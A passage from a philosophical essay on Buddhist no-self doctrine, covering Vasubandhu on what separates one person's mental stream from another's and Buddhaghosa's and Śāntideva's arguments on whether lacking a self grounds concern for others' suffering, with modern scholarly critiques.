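Ṭhānissaro points out that the Upaniṣads differ in their accounts of the self, and that some describe it as finite, so Yājñavalkya represents only one of several Upaniṣadic views. Albahari disputes the standard view that the Buddha rejected the Upaniṣadic ātman. If she is right, the Buddhist and Upaniṣadic teachings are closer than most textbooks suggest.

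On the usual reading, however, Yājñavalkya and the Buddhist leave opposite things unexplained. If a single subject has everyone's experiences, Yājñavalkya has to explain why Anna feels nothing when Ben bites on his bad tooth. The Buddhist can account for this, since the pain arises from Ben's tooth and nerves and not from hers, but has to explain why feelings and memories are divided into Ben's and Anna's if nobody owns them.

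## Vasubandhu on what keeps one stream apart from another

Nāgasena left open what keeps one person's series of events apart from another's. Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century CE, had to address the question because his opponents kept raising it. *Abhidharma* works systematise the Buddha's teaching by analysing the world into its basic elements. Vasubandhu's *Treasury of Abhidharma* (*Abhidharmakośa*) summarises in verse the doctrines of a Buddhist school in Kashmir, and his prose commentary, the *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, often disagrees with them. *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)* (Hanner 2021) reports that scholars think he composed the ninth and last chapter as a separate treatise, since it has no verses of its own. In it he debates first with fellow Buddhists who believe in a person, and then with non-Buddhists who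 believe in a permanent self.

### Pots, water and persons

Vasubandhu counts something as ultimately real only if we could still think of it as the same kind of thing after breaking it up and after removing its other qualities in thought. A pot fails the first part of this test, because nobody would think its broken pieces were a pot. Water passes the first part, since half a cup of water is still water, but it fails the second, because nothing remains to think of as water once we remove its wetness, colour and other qualities in thought. Pots and water therefore exist only conventionally. What passes both parts is a *dharma*, a simple element such as a patch of colour, a moment of pain or an intention. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, points out that Vasubandhu still counts ordinary talk of pots and water as conventionally true, because it indirectly reflects how the dharmas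 are.

A person fails the test because a person is a collection of many dharmas spread out over time. The dharmas do not last either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* gives roughly this argument. A cause has to produce a thing, and destruction is not a thing, so nothing external can cause a thing's destruction. Things must therefore perish by their own nature, which they have from the start, so they perish at once. On this view, nothing in Ben today was there yesterday, and nothing persists through his stream to hold it together.

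### Looking for a self

Vasubandhu recognises two ways of finding out what exists. People perceive colours, sounds, smells, tastes and textures, and are directly aware of mental objects and of the mind itself. They infer the rest. For example, if two people attend to the same apple and one sees it but the other, who is blind, does not, seeing must have a further cause, the faculty of sight, which the blind person lacks. In Stcherbatsky's *The Soul theory of the Buddhists* (1919), an English translation of the chapter from the Tibetan, Vasubandhu says that no inference of this kind leads to a self, and concludes that there isn't one. Descartes thought he could infer from his thinking that there was a thing that thinks. Vasubandhu would have replied that a passing thought shows only that a passing event occurred.

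Das sets out the argument with a name for each premise:

1. *Non-Vacuity.* The word "self" refers to something, namely whatever "I" stands for, has experiences and acts, and persists through time.
2. *Knowability.* If "self" refers to something, perception or inference can establish what it refers to.
3. *Absence of Evidence.* Neither perception nor inference can establish a part of the person that is separate from the aggregates and plays these roles.
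4. *Role Sufficiency.* A stream of aggregates can play them.
5. So "self" refers to a stream of aggregates.

Vasubandhu lets people go on using the word "self" for the stream of aggregates, but he denies that it names an inner agent who drops one set at death and picks up another.

Das doubts Knowability as it stands, since there might be things that nobody can perceive or infer. He prefers the weaker principle that nobody has a reason to believe in such things, which makes the argument an appeal to parsimony. He also points out that Vasubandhu never states Role Sufficiency. Without it, the argument shows only that "self" names nothing beyond the aggregates, which leaves open the possibility that the word names nothing at all, as some other Buddhists thought.

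Most of Vasubandhu's critics attacked Absence of Evidence. Philosophers of the Nyāya school, Brahmins who specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, held that memory and desire are evidence from which people can infer a self. Vasubandhu therefore has to show that a stream without an owner can remember, want things and say "I". Whether he succeeds decides both the third and fourth premises.

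He also asks what a self would contribute. The Vaiśeṣikas, close allies of the Nyāya school, held that thoughts arise when a permanent self comes into contact with an inner organ. Vasubandhu asks why the thoughts change if neither the self nor the organ does. His opponent suggests that the self contains a variety of stored impressions. Vasubandhu replies that the impressions can then explain the change without a self, which he compares to the spells that a quack mutters while ordinary medicine cures the patient. Titlin (2019), in *The Polemics Between the Buddhists and the Vaisheshikas on the Self*, thinks that some of Vasubandhu's other objections depend on Buddhist assumptions. For example, one objection assumes that two eternal substances could not unite without changing, which the Vaiśeṣikas had no reason to accept. The comparison with the quack assumes only that a good explanation has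 no unnecessary parts. To answer it, a Vaiśeṣika must name something that impressions cannot do without a self, and the obvious candidate is belonging to somebody.

### A person neither the same nor different

The Vātsīputrīyas, a Buddhist school also known as the Personalists, held that a person (*pudgala*) really exists in dependence on the aggregates and is neither identical with them nor different from them. They reasoned that a person different from the aggregates would be an eternal soul, which the Buddha rejected, while a person identical with them would not exist at all. They compared the person to a fire, which needs fuel but is neither the fuel nor entirely separate from it.

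This view seems to help with the bundling problem. If Ben is something more than his aggregates, the ache may be his because of how it relates to Ben. Das describes the view as a theory of emergence, in which a person arises when aggregates enter into certain relations and has powers the aggregates lack.

Vasubandhu answers that the person must be either real or only a name for the aggregates. If it is real, it has its own nature and differs from the aggregates, as they differ from one another. It must also have a cause, or else it is eternal. If it is only a name, he has no objection. The Personalists accept neither description and repeat that the person is "conditioned by" the aggregates, so he asks what that means. It might mean that people apply the word "person" when they notice aggregates, in which case the word refers to the aggregates, just as "milk" refers to a certain colour, taste,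 smell and texture taken together. Or it might mean that the aggregates produce the person. But they change at every moment, so a person they produced would change too, and could not give Ben the continuity the Personalists wanted for him.

Vasubandhu handles the fire in the same way. In everyday speech, fuel is wood and fire is its flames. These exist at different times, like milk and curds, so they are different things. A scholar might instead call the heat in a burning log "fire" and its other elements "fuel", but these are also different things. If the whole burning log is both fire and fuel, the two are the same. Vasubandhu finds no sense in which fire and fuel are neither the same nor different.

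The weakest step is the one about milk. Das traces it to a general theory of reference, on which a word refers to a kind of thing if competent speakers normally apply it because they have first become aware of things of that kind. This seems too quick, since a doctor may apply the word "measles" on seeing a rash, yet the word names the infection, not the rash. A Personalist could similarly say that people recognise Ben by his aggregates but still mean the person when they say "Ben". This reply would keep the person from being a mere name, but it would not explain bundling. The person depends on one set of aggregates and not the other, so something must already have sorted them into Ben's and Anna's before there is a Ben for the ache to belong to.

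The Personalists also asked why, if a person is nothing but aggregates, the Buddha refused to say whether a living being is the same as its body. Vasubandhu replies with a story in which King Milinda demands a straight answer to that question from the monk Nāgasena. Nāgasena asks him whether the mangoes on the tree in his palace are sour or sweet, and Milinda protests that there is no such tree. Vasubandhu also quotes an earlier Buddhist, Kumāralābha, who compared the Buddha to a tigress carrying her cub in her teeth. If she grips too hard, she wounds the cub, as belief in an eternal self wounds people. If she grips too loosely, it falls, as people do who think that nobody is responsible for anything. Vasubandhu therefore agrees with Bhikkhu Bodhi that the Buddha knew there was no self and kept quiet for the sake of the person asking.

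### Why "I" does not name another body

Late in the chapter, a non-Buddhist opponent asks why anyone would act if there were no self. Vasubandhu says that people act in the hope that "I" will be happy and will not suffer. The opponent asks what this "I" is, and Vasubandhu answers that it is the aggregates, because people are attached to them and because people say "I am fair", "I am fat" and "I am old", which describe a body, not an immaterial self.

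Das finds neither reason convincing. A Brahmin would say that Ben saves money out of love for the lasting Ben who will spend it. Vasubandhu could reply that Ben mistakes his aggregates for a lasting self, but that is too close to the conclusion Vasubandhu is trying to prove. People also often speak loosely when they say things like "I am fat". A driver says "I am parked out the back" without believing that she is a car. The opponent in the chapter similarly mentions a man who calls his servant "just I".

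The opponent then asks why, if "I" can refer to a body, it can't refer to someone else's body.

Vasubandhu answers that the thought "I" arises only with regard to the body or mind with which it is connected, because of a habit that has no beginning in the round of rebirths. When the opponent asks what the connection is, Vasubandhu says it is cause and effect. Das develops this into the rule that, on any occasion, "I" refers to whichever aggregates, mental or bodily or both, bring about that thought in the right way. When Ben looks in the mirror and thinks "I am going bald", his body prompts the thought, and when he thinks "I am worried", his own worry does.

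The qualification "in the right way" is needed because a causal connection between a body and an "I"-thought is not enough. Das imagines a person whose wiring makes her think "I am thin" whenever she sees that somebody else is thin. If Anna were wired this way but not thin herself, seeing that Ben is thin would make her think "I am thin." Ben's body would cause the thought through her perception, just as her own body normally does, but she would be thinking something false about herself.

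Das finds a better answer in Vasubandhu's account of the origin of "I"-thoughts. Vasubandhu says that an "I"-thought is caused by an earlier mental event that is shaped by previous "I"-thoughts, distorted by ignorance, and directed at its own stream. People are born with the disposition to have such thoughts and do not learn it from other speakers. Anna's traces of earlier "I"-thoughts concern the stream in which they occur, so a normal Anna cannot use "I" for Ben, and the wired-up Anna misuses the word.

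This explains why Anna calls one stream "I" and not the other, but it refers to the trace's *own* stream, so it assumes the streams are already separate and doesn't explain what makes a stream one stream. Hanner (2018) raises a different difficulty in *Moral Agency and the Paradox of Self-Interested Concern for the Future*. In Hanner's account, Vasubandhu can tell Caitra from a cow, or any individual from another, by speaking only of aggregates. But to explain how a person tells *herself* from others, he has to bring in the deluded sense of being someone, which he wants people to lose. This is less of a problem for bundling than it seems, because the delusion does not create the boundary between streams. Anna would still not feel the pain in Ben's tooth if she lost her sense of "I" altogether.

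### Memory and the cow

The opponent now asks whom the "I"-thought belongs to, and Vasubandhu points back to his own earlier remarks on memory. He does not name the opponent here. Stcherbatsky takes the opponent to be a Personalist, while Das takes him to be a Nyāya philosopher.

Their disagreement begins with how momentary minds can remember anything. According to Vasubandhu, a memory arises when a special kind of mental event occurs. The mind must turn towards the remembered thing and have an idea that resembles it or is linked to it in some other way, and grief, pain or distraction must not get in the way. The event must also be causally linked to an earlier experience of the thing. Das explains this link by a trace. When someone tastes a raspberry sorbet and notes its colour and texture, this leaves a trace that lasts only a moment but produces another like it, and so on down the stream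 until the conditions for a conscious memory are right. Eihmanis (2023), in *Vasubandhu’s No-Self Causal Theory of Memory*, argues that Vasubandhu was among the first philosophers anywhere to hold a causal theory of memory.

The opponent objects that, on this view, one mind perceives and another remembers, so Yajñadatta might remember what Devadatta saw. (Indian philosophers used these names much as English lawyers use John Doe.) Vasubandhu denies this, saying that mental moments are related as cause and effect within one stream but not between two people's streams.

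On Vasubandhu's account, "Caitra remembers" means that a memory has appeared in the stream that people call Caitra. His opponent insists that the memory must belong to somebody, as a cow belongs to Caitra. Vasubandhu asks what it is to own a cow, and the opponent replies that the owner can use her as he likes, for milk or to pull a load. Vasubandhu then asks where the owner of a memory is supposed to send it, and for what purpose. The opponent answers that he sends it to the thing remembered, in order to remember. Vasubandhu sarcastically praises this answer, since it means the owner must use a memory he already has in order to get it.

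The only remaining way anyone could control a memory is by producing it, so Vasubandhu concludes that to own something is to be a cause of it. Even Caitra's ownership of the cow, he says, is only a matter of the aggregates called Caitra causing changes in the aggregates called a cow, which occupy another place.

The philosopher Jonardon Ganeri calls this account of ownership "less than convincing". Hanner agrees and adds that the opponent had in mind an owner who keeps many memories over many years, whereas Vasubandhu offers a cause that produces one memory and is gone. To repair the account, Hanner suggests that the owner of a memory is the conventional person whose aggregates include its cause. But this again assumes that the aggregates are already grouped into persons.

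Even the example of the cow doesn't quite work. A thief who milks her at night causes changes in her, and so does a dog that chases her, but neither owns her. Das allows for this by saying that ownership consists only in certain causal connections. In a village, custom and law settle which connections count, and the neighbours can testify that Caitra paid for the cow, but there is no custom for deciding whose toothache it is.

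### A borrowed birthday

Das gives an example that shows how much depends on specifying the connection. It goes step by step like this:

1. On his fifth birthday, Yajñadatta blows out the candles on his cake.
2. The experience leaves a trace, which reproduces itself in him for years.
3. The trace gives rise to a memory, and he tells Devadatta about that birthday.
4. Devadatta listens and pictures the scene, and this leaves a trace in him.
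5. Long afterwards, Devadatta seems to remember blowing out the candles on his own fifth birthday.

Devadatta does not remember this, since he never did it. But his experience resembles Yajñadatta's, and an unbroken series of causes leads from one to the other. Vasubandhu's reply that two people's minds are not related as cause and effect cannot be literally true here. He must mean that the causal connection is of the wrong *kind*, and he doesn't say which kind that is.

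Vasubandhu does distinguish kinds of cause elsewhere. Hanner discusses a passage in which Vasubandhu counts everything that fails to prevent an event among its causes. When someone objects that everybody would then be guilty of every murder, Vasubandhu replies that only the chief cause is the agent. This clears bystanders of guilt, but it doesn't explain what keeps Devadatta's stream apart from Yajñadatta's. If Yajñadatta pinches Devadatta, the pinch is a good candidate for the chief cause of the pain, but the pain is still Devadatta's.

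A more promising suggestion is that a memory cannot be passed on in words. Devadatta heard the story from Yajñadatta, whereas a real memory comes only through traces. This rule gives the right verdict without mentioning two persons, but it also applies when there is only one. Suppose Yajñadatta forgets the party completely and then reads about it in his old diary. He now knows that he blew out the candles, but he does not remember doing it. If every route through words marked a boundary between people, the boy who kept the diary and the man who read it would be two different people. So the rule separates remembering from being told, which is not the same as separating one stream from another.

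The rule also doesn't cover every case. If a surgeon copied the trace from Yajñadatta to Devadatta while neither spoke, each step would be from trace to trace. Vasubandhu could accept that Devadatta really remembers the party, but then one person could remember another's experience, and memory would no longer be a reliable guide to who is who. He could instead require the traces to stay within a single stream. That gives the answer most people would expect, but it assumes the boundary that the causal account was supposed to supply.

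Buddhists of Vasubandhu's tradition also held that the conditions of every mental event include an immediately preceding event of a corresponding kind. When Devadatta hears about the party, his hearing depends on the sound, on his ear and on the moment of consciousness just before. Yajñadatta's speech contributes the sound but not that earlier moment. So one can define a stream as the series one gets by tracing each conscious event back to its immediate predecessor. Tracing Devadatta's false memory back in this way leads to whatever Devadatta was doing when he was five, and never to Yajñadatta's cake. The definition uses only events and one relation between them, without referring to persons.

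### The teacher and the pupil

Nyāya philosophers questioned this relation. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the school's founding text at around the same period, based his argument on desire. He held that when a man who once enjoyed a fruit sees another like it and wants it, the same subject must have tasted the first and seen the second. If there were only a series of separate cognitions, each confined to its own object, they could no more be connected than cognitions in different bodies can.

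A Buddhist would answer that the later cognition arises from the earlier one, as a rice plant grows from rice and not from barley. Uddyotakara, who defended Vātsyāyana in the sixth century, objected that a cause and its effect are still two things, so Devadatta's thought today is as distinct from his thought yesterday as it is from Yajñadatta's. Uddyotakara's school also argued that if causation is enough for memory, a pupil ought to remember the teacher's experiences, because the teacher's understanding causes the pupil's. Nāgasena's case of King Milinda learning a verse as a boy is open to the same objection.

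Later Buddhists replied by distinguishing the main, or material, cause of a thing from the conditions that assist it. Clay becomes a pot, while the potter and his wheel only help. In the same way, the pupil's own previous state of mind becomes his understanding, and the teacher's lesson assists. They also compared an experience to red dye on a cotton seed, which colors the cotton that grows from that seed but not the cotton on other plants. Likewise, an experience produces its later results only in the series where it left an impression.

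Clay is easily recognized as the material of a pot because it is still there in the pot, but a momentary mental event leaves no material behind by which to recognize it. Resemblance can't settle the matter either, because it can pick out the wrong cause. When a pupil finally understands a verse, his understanding is much more like the teacher's than like his own confusion a moment earlier.

A Buddhist can give a better answer by considering everything that the new state inherits. The teacher supplied one item, the meaning of a verse. The pupil's language, his fear of the teacher, his liking for mangoes and his memories of home all came from his own previous moment. On this proposal, an event belongs to the stream from which it inherits its whole stock of traces, and we can state this without assuming that the teacher and pupil are two persons. But inheritance comes in degrees. The more of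 Yajñadatta's traces the surgeon copies into Devadatta, the less clear it becomes which stream the result continues.

Uddyotakara argues for the self from the fact that people recall their experiences as "mine". His argument appears in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, by Kamlashila and Jha, Ganganatha Jha's English translation of an eighth-century Buddhist work that quotes many opponents. Devadatta sees a colour, tastes a flavour and feels a texture, and he recalls all of them as his. Uddyotakara infers that these cognitions must have a single cause as well as many. In his example, several men agree to throw clothes to a dancing girl as soon as she glances at them. Each man sees the glance for himself, but the one glance brings their separate cognitions together. The self is supposed to bring Devadatta's cognitions together in a similar way.

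The example supports the Buddhist position at least as well. The men act together because of a shared signal and an earlier agreement, though no one has all their experiences. If unity requires only this kind of coordination, suitable causes can provide it. But none of the men recalls another's view of the dancer as "mine", and that kind of recall is what Uddyotakara needs to explain. Still, he was right that something must explain why this case differs from that of one man who sees, tastes and touches a mango.

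Eltschinger and Ratié (2013), in *Self, No-Self, and Salvation*, call this unity of cognitions the leading argument for a self, and they find it strange that Dharmakīrti, who answered Uddyotakara on other subjects, ignored it. They suggest that he may have thought his proof that everything is momentary was enough. That proof would rule out a permanent owner, but it does not explain why Anna's seeing and tasting at one moment go together while Anna's seeing and Ben's tasting do not. David Hume had much the same problem with his bundle theory of the self in the eighteenth century.

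Vasubandhu could use the body to tell two streams apart. When the opponent asks who is in pain if there is no self, he says that pain arises in a basis, as blossom does on a tree, and that the basis is the six senses: sight, hearing, smell, taste, touch and the mental sense. At the dinner table, Ben's ache depends on his bodily senses and Anna's worry on hers, and their bodies are in different places. This is enough to distinguish two people at a table without appealing to a self.

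A body lasts only one lifetime, though, and Vasubandhu believed that a stream continues through rebirth in a new body. The Buddha said that he had once been a teacher called Sunetra, and Vasubandhu explains that the two belong to one series, just as people say that the same fire has crossed a plain although it is burning different grass. Buddhists also believed in rebirth in realms where beings have no bodies, and two streams there could not be told apart by location. Fires can also divide and merge, which few people expect minds to do.

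Buddhist authorities described meditative states in which every kind of consciousness stops, leaving gaps in the series of conscious moments. If each conscious moment needs one just before it, it is hard to see how consciousness could start again, or why the one that starts should be the meditator's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Vasubandhu leaves this problem unsolved in the *Treasury*. In his later works, including the *Twenty Verses*, he defended the Yogācāra view that the world is only appearance. (Some scholars suspect that a different Vasubandhu wrote these.) Yogācāra philosophers filled these gaps with a "store consciousness", which carries the traces beneath ordinary awareness. This keeps the meditator's stream going, but Anna and Ben each have a store consciousness, and we still need to explain what makes the two separate.

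## Suffering without an owner: Buddhaghosa and Śāntideva on concern for others

Even if nobody can say exactly what separates Ben's stream from Anna's, we can ask whether the separation gives Anna less reason to care about Ben's toothache than about her own. Buddhists usually discussed this question in connection with the *bodhisattva*, someone who resolves to become a buddha for the sake of all beings and spends countless lives working towards it.

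In the third chapter of the *Treasury of Abhidharma*, commenting on verse 94, Vasubandhu imagines someone asking what bodhisattvas gain by taking so much trouble. He answers that their own good consists in the good of others. When the questioner doubts this, Vasubandhu replies that some people are cruel enough to enjoy the suffering of others even when they gain nothing by it, so there may also be people who enjoy helping for no gain. He then describes ordinary selfishness as equally odd. Through long habit, people who do not understand the aggregates become attached to them, although the aggregates are not a self, and endure great pain for their sake. Through the opposite habit, bodhisattvas withdraw their self-love from the aggregates, come to care more about others, and endure pain for them instead.

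On this account, self-love rests on a mistake. Das quotes another passage of the *Treasury* in which Vasubandhu explains that the aggregates are real, but people wrongly treat them as an agent, a subject and something under their control. If Anna saw through this mistake, she would lose one motive for putting herself first, but she would not necessarily gain a motive for helping Ben, since she might become detached from everything. For Vasubandhu, bodhisattvas have to practise compassion, and he does not suggest that it follows from seeing that there is no self.

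### Four people and some bandits

Buddhaghosa, a Theravāda scholar who worked in Sri Lanka in the fifth century, gives detailed instructions for this kind of practice in the *Visuddhimagga* ("Path of Purification"), a meditation manual. In the ninth chapter (translated by Ñāṇamoli, 1956), he explains how a monk develops loving-kindness, the wish that beings be happy.

The monk first wishes himself happy, but only as an example, to see that other beings want to be happy and dread pain as he does. Buddhaghosa says that a monk could wish himself happy for a thousand years without reaching deep concentration. The monk then turns to a teacher he respects, a dear friend, a neutral person and finally an enemy. As a warning, Buddhaghosa tells of a man whom a monk had told to begin with a person he loved. The man chose his wife, locked himself in his room to meditate, and spent the night beating on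 the wall in his eagerness to get to her.

The enemy is the hardest case, and Buddhaghosa lists many remedies for resentment, which the monk tries in turn until one works. Two draw on no-self. The monk may reflect that states last only a moment, so the aggregates that wronged him have already ceased. Or he may break the enemy down into parts and ask which of them he is angry with: the hairs of the head, the urine, the earth element or the feeling aggregate. His anger then has nothing to rest on, "like a mustard seed on the point of an awl".

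Buddhaghosa offers these reflections as remedies for anger, not as proofs. As arguments, they would prove too much, because if there is nobody for the monk to be angry with, it is hard to see whom he is supposed to wish well. Buddhaghosa also tells the monk to reflect that his enemy was probably once his mother, and that each of them will inherit the results of his own deeds. Both thoughts assume that a person somehow continues from life to life. If the monk is still angry after all these reflections, Buddhaghosa advises him to give his enemy a gift.

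When the resentment has gone, the monk can "break down the barriers", which Buddhaghosa explains with a test. The monk is sitting with a friend, a neutral person and an enemy when bandits demand one of the four, to kill him and offer the blood of his throat. If the monk thinks "let them take this one", he has not broken down the barriers. He has also failed if he thinks "let them take me", because he would then be seeking the harm of one person and the welfare of the other three. He succeeds only when he sees no one among the four whom he would hand over.

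Buddhaghosa thinks that the monk who offers himself, whom many moralists would praise, still treats one of the four as a special case, just as he would if he offered someone else. The test concerns only what the monk wishes, and would not help him decide whom to save if he could save only one.

These barriers separate the people a monk loves from those he hates or hardly notices, rather than one mind from another. Buddhaghosa says that the successful meditator treats all beings as equal to himself, without making the distinction "this is another being", but the monk with the bandits still knows that there are four people. His reason for equal concern is that the others want to be happy as he does. Someone who believed in four Cartesian selves could accept this reason and adopt the same practice.

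### Śāntideva's argument

Śāntideva, an Indian monk, went further and used no-self as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates him to the late seventh to mid-eighth centuries, since another author quotes him in a work written by 763. His long poem on the bodhisattva's way of life, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is still one of the most popular works in Tibetan Buddhism. Most of his argument about self and others is in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter, on meditation. It runs roughly as follows:

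1. Everyone wants happiness and dreads suffering, just as I do. If I protect myself and not others, something must make me special.
2. I cannot justify this by saying that their suffering does not hurt me. The suffering of my future body does not hurt me now, yet I take steps to prevent it.
3. I cannot reply that the future sufferer will be me. One being dies, and another is born.
4. Nor can I say that each sufferer should look after its own pain. A pain in the foot does not belong to the hand, yet the hand protects the foot.
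5. It may be that I favour myself out of a habitual sense of "I". But that sense is mistaken, and I should give up what is mistaken as far as I can.
6. A stream and a collection are unreal, like a queue or an army. So there is nobody to whom suffering belongs.
7. Since all sufferings are without an owner, nothing distinguishes mine from anyone else's. Each is to be prevented simply because it is suffering.
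8. Everybody agrees that suffering is to be prevented. If any of it is, then all of it is.

Śāntideva ends with the alternative that if sorrow is not to be avoided, one should not avoid it for oneself either (*Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103*, Tsadra's translation). He presumably thinks nobody would accept this.

The argument may have more than one author. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) report in *The Śāntideva Passage* that the oldest known version of the poem is much shorter and names its author as Akṣayamati, which may be another name for Śāntideva. A later editor moved a group of verses from the chapter on effort to the chapter on meditation and added others, including those about suffering without an owner. In the older verses, the bodhisattva is to look after other beings as parts of one world, as the hand looks after the foot. The editor seems to have thought that the sense of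 self was the problem, which would explain why the passage contains two lines of thought, one based on how alike people are and the other on there being no self.

The comparison with one's own future (steps 2 and 3) is the most original part, but it has an obvious reply. Priest and colleagues point out that someone with a hangover is suffering because of what he himself drank the night before. His future lies in the same causal series as his present, and other people's futures do not. Śāntideva also words the comparison badly, because he says outright that it is another who is born, whereas Nāgasena had carefully said "neither the same nor another".

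The example of the hand and the foot helps answer step 4, though it seems a poor comparison for Anna and Ben, who are not parts of one working body. The opponent says that only the one who feels a pain has a reason to remove it. But the hand pulls a thorn out of the foot without feeling the pain, so the opponent needs a different rule, one that mentions belonging to the same body or person. In a Tibetan commentary on Tsadra, the opponent then replies that people habitually regard their earlier and later bodies as one person, and that this justifies the help.

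Śāntideva answers with the examples of a queue and an army. Prajñākaramati, an Indian commentator of the tenth or eleventh century, explains that a queue is nothing apart from the ants in it, and an army nothing apart from its elephants, horses and foot soldiers. He also considers the best objection, that even without a self there is still a single series, and it makes sense for a person to ward off harm within that series. He replies that "series" is only a convenient word the buddhas use for moments that succeed one another as cause and effect.

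This reply does not fully answer the objection. Even if a queue is nothing more than the people in it, their order still matters to them. Vasubandhu had tried to explain ownership by causal relations between events, and those relations remain even if the series is not an additional thing. An egoist who accepts Prajñākaramati's account can still say, without mentioning a series, that she cares most about whatever her present state of mind will cause in the usual way.

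### Two banks of a river

Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka ("Middle Way") school, which goes back to Nāgārjuna in about the second century CE. In the *Treasury*, Vasubandhu reduces persons to dharmas but goes no further. Madhyamaka philosophers hold that dharmas also depend on other things, so nothing has a nature purely of its own. They call this *emptiness*. On this view, a pain is only conventionally real, like the person who has it.

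A verse passage in the *Training Anthology* (*Śikṣāsamuccaya*), the other major work attributed to Śāntideva, compares self and other to the two banks of a river. Which bank is the far one depends on where a person stands, and it changes when she crosses. In the same way, Ben is "other" to Anna, and she is "other" to him. The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab, whom Priest and colleagues translate, also says that self and others exist conventionally, in mutual dependence. A teaching published by the Tara Institute makes a similar point about night and morning, and concludes that things that depend on each other cannot truly exist in their own right.

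If being "other" is like being "far", then Anna cannot say that Ben's pain matters less because of some quality of its own. But a relative fact can still be important. A woman is a mother only in relation to her child, and most people think this relation gives her special reasons to look after that child. The comparison also keeps self and other distinct, since a river has two banks, so Śāntideva is not saying, as Yājñavalkya did, that there is really only one self.

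The comparison does suggest that the point of view can shift. Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.115* translates a later verse in which Śāntideva says that habit has produced the notion of a self in a body that has none, and asks why it could not produce the same notion about other beings. His question is very close to Vasubandhu's remark about the bodhisattvas' opposite habit. His argument here is also more limited than the one about ownerless suffering, because it shows only that Anna could come to care about Ben as she does about herself.

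Madhyamaka is a problem for that argument. Steps 6 and 7 seem to depend on a contrast between persons, who are unreal, and sufferings, which are real enough to need preventing. Vasubandhu could draw this contrast, but for a Mādhyamika both exist only conventionally. Priest and colleagues observe that if we could disregard whatever exists only conventionally, we could disregard suffering as well.

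One solution is that Śāntideva was arguing from his opponents' premises. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, suggests that Śāntideva is addressing Buddhists who believe that pains are real but persons are not, and showing that even they ought to be altruists. Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, similarly thinks that the eighth chapter is one stage of a graded teaching, which Śāntideva corrects when he introduces emptiness in the ninth. This reading makes the passage consistent with the rest of the poem, but a convinced Mādhyamika would need a different argument.

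### Does a pain need someone to feel it?

The British scholar Paul Williams gives the most thorough criticism of the argument in *Altruism and reality*. Nearly half the book is an essay subtitled "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path".

Williams thinks that Śāntideva has to choose between two positions, neither of which works. If he denies only that persons exist ultimately, Anna and Ben are still conventionally different people, and Anna can be as selfish as before, because all she needs is some way of telling herself apart from Ben. If he denies that persons exist even conventionally, selfishness makes no sense, but neither does compassion. A bodhisattva could not tell who was in pain and who was comfortable, and there would be no bodhisattva to do the helping.

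Harris answers that Śāntideva can take the first position. Śāntideva only has to show that Anna has no good reason to be selfish, not that she cannot be. Harris borrows from Barbra Clayton, who compares the argument to arguments against discrimination. Someone who treats two groups differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. A lasting self would have given Anna such a difference, but if she is the same person as her future self only by convention, she has to find another.

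Siderits goes further and argues that people have the convention of treating a series of events as one person because it reduces suffering. Someone who regards tomorrow's hangover as her own is less likely to drink too much. Children have to learn to think this way, he says, and a small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not much care about whoever will be sorry. But if the convention exists to prevent suffering, there is no good reason to limit concern to one's own suffering. Anna looks after her own teeth because she is well placed to do so, and when she is equally well placed to help Ben, she has the same reason to help him. The bodhisattva's exercises complete the training that made her a person by extending her concern to others.

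Williams objected that concern for one's own future has a biological origin. Siderits (2000), in *Reply to Paul Williams*, answers that spiders may be born with such behaviour but human brains are unfinished at birth, and that our ancestors were the early humans who taught their young to plan ahead. This does not help his case much, because if the habit spread by helping some families survive, its function was to benefit those families, not to reduce suffering everywhere. Siderits would do better to argue that the convention of caring about one's own future is justified today because it reduces suffering, whatever its origin. Even then, a critic may think something else justifies it, such as people's wish to lead lives of their own.

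Williams's other main objection is that there cannot be a pain without a subject, just as there cannot be a dent without something dented. He argues that to say there is a pain is to say that someone is in a certain state or is undergoing a certain change. Descartes relied on a similar principle when he inferred a thinking thing from his thoughts.

Siderits accepts that pains always have subjects conventionally, so Śāntideva's argument does not require pains that nobody feels. It does require that pains do not *ultimately* have subjects. Siderits admits that the argument would fail if they did, but he does not think Williams has shown this. The subject in "Anna is in pain" may disappear under further analysis, as a queue does when we see that it is only the people in it. Experienced meditators also agree that pain hurts by its nature but still report pains without a subject. Their reports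 show that a pain can occur without any *sense* of a subject, but Siderits needs the stronger claim that pains ultimately have no subject.

Both sides can agree that a toothache depends on a body and many other conditions. They disagree over whether it also needs an owner distinct from these. Williams's analysis does not establish such an owner, because "someone" could refer to the whole living body and its states. But an egoist may need nothing more than that body and its states. If Anna's pains are those that occur in one particular body and depend on its nerves, she can tell them apart from Ben's and prefer to be rid of them.

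Williams also raises the bundling problem, asking why your surprise at my sneeze isn't part of *me*. Vasubandhu's account faced the same worry, that nobody can pick out the right causal connections without already knowing which events belong to which person.

In the example Siderits takes up, an irritated nose causes a sneeze, which brings relief and also startles somebody into dropping a cup. The relief depends on the same nose as the sneeze, but the surprise depends on an ear. The ear stays close to the hand that drops the cup, while the ear and the nose may soon be in different rooms, where the states of one can no longer affect the other. Siderits proposes grouping events to include as many as possible while keeping the causal connections among them as dense as possible. This puts the relief with the sneeze and the surprise with the dropped cup.

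This account is better than Vasubandhu's because it groups events without mentioning persons and does not depend on a single kind of causal link. Siderits concedes in his reply that it is not immediately obvious how to construct such groups. The account also allows one series to divide into two, each densely connected with what came before, and he is willing to accept this.

However, if streams really are dense clusters of causes and effects, then the boundary between Anna and Ben is more than a way of speaking, and Anna has the relevant difference that Clayton's comparison requires. A better Buddhist answer to the bundling problem therefore also gives the egoist a stronger argument. Siderits would say that the density of the connections explains why Anna is usually the best person to prevent her own pains, but does not make those pains any worse than Ben's. That seems right about how bad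 the pains are, but the metaphysics does not decide whether Anna may still give extra weight to the ones connected with her.

### Altruism or indifference

Śāntideva treats "prevent no suffering at all" as absurd, but Harris asks what would stop an opponent from choosing it. Almost everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented while believing that those who suffer are lasting persons. If they gave up that belief, they might also stop agreeing that suffering should be prevented.

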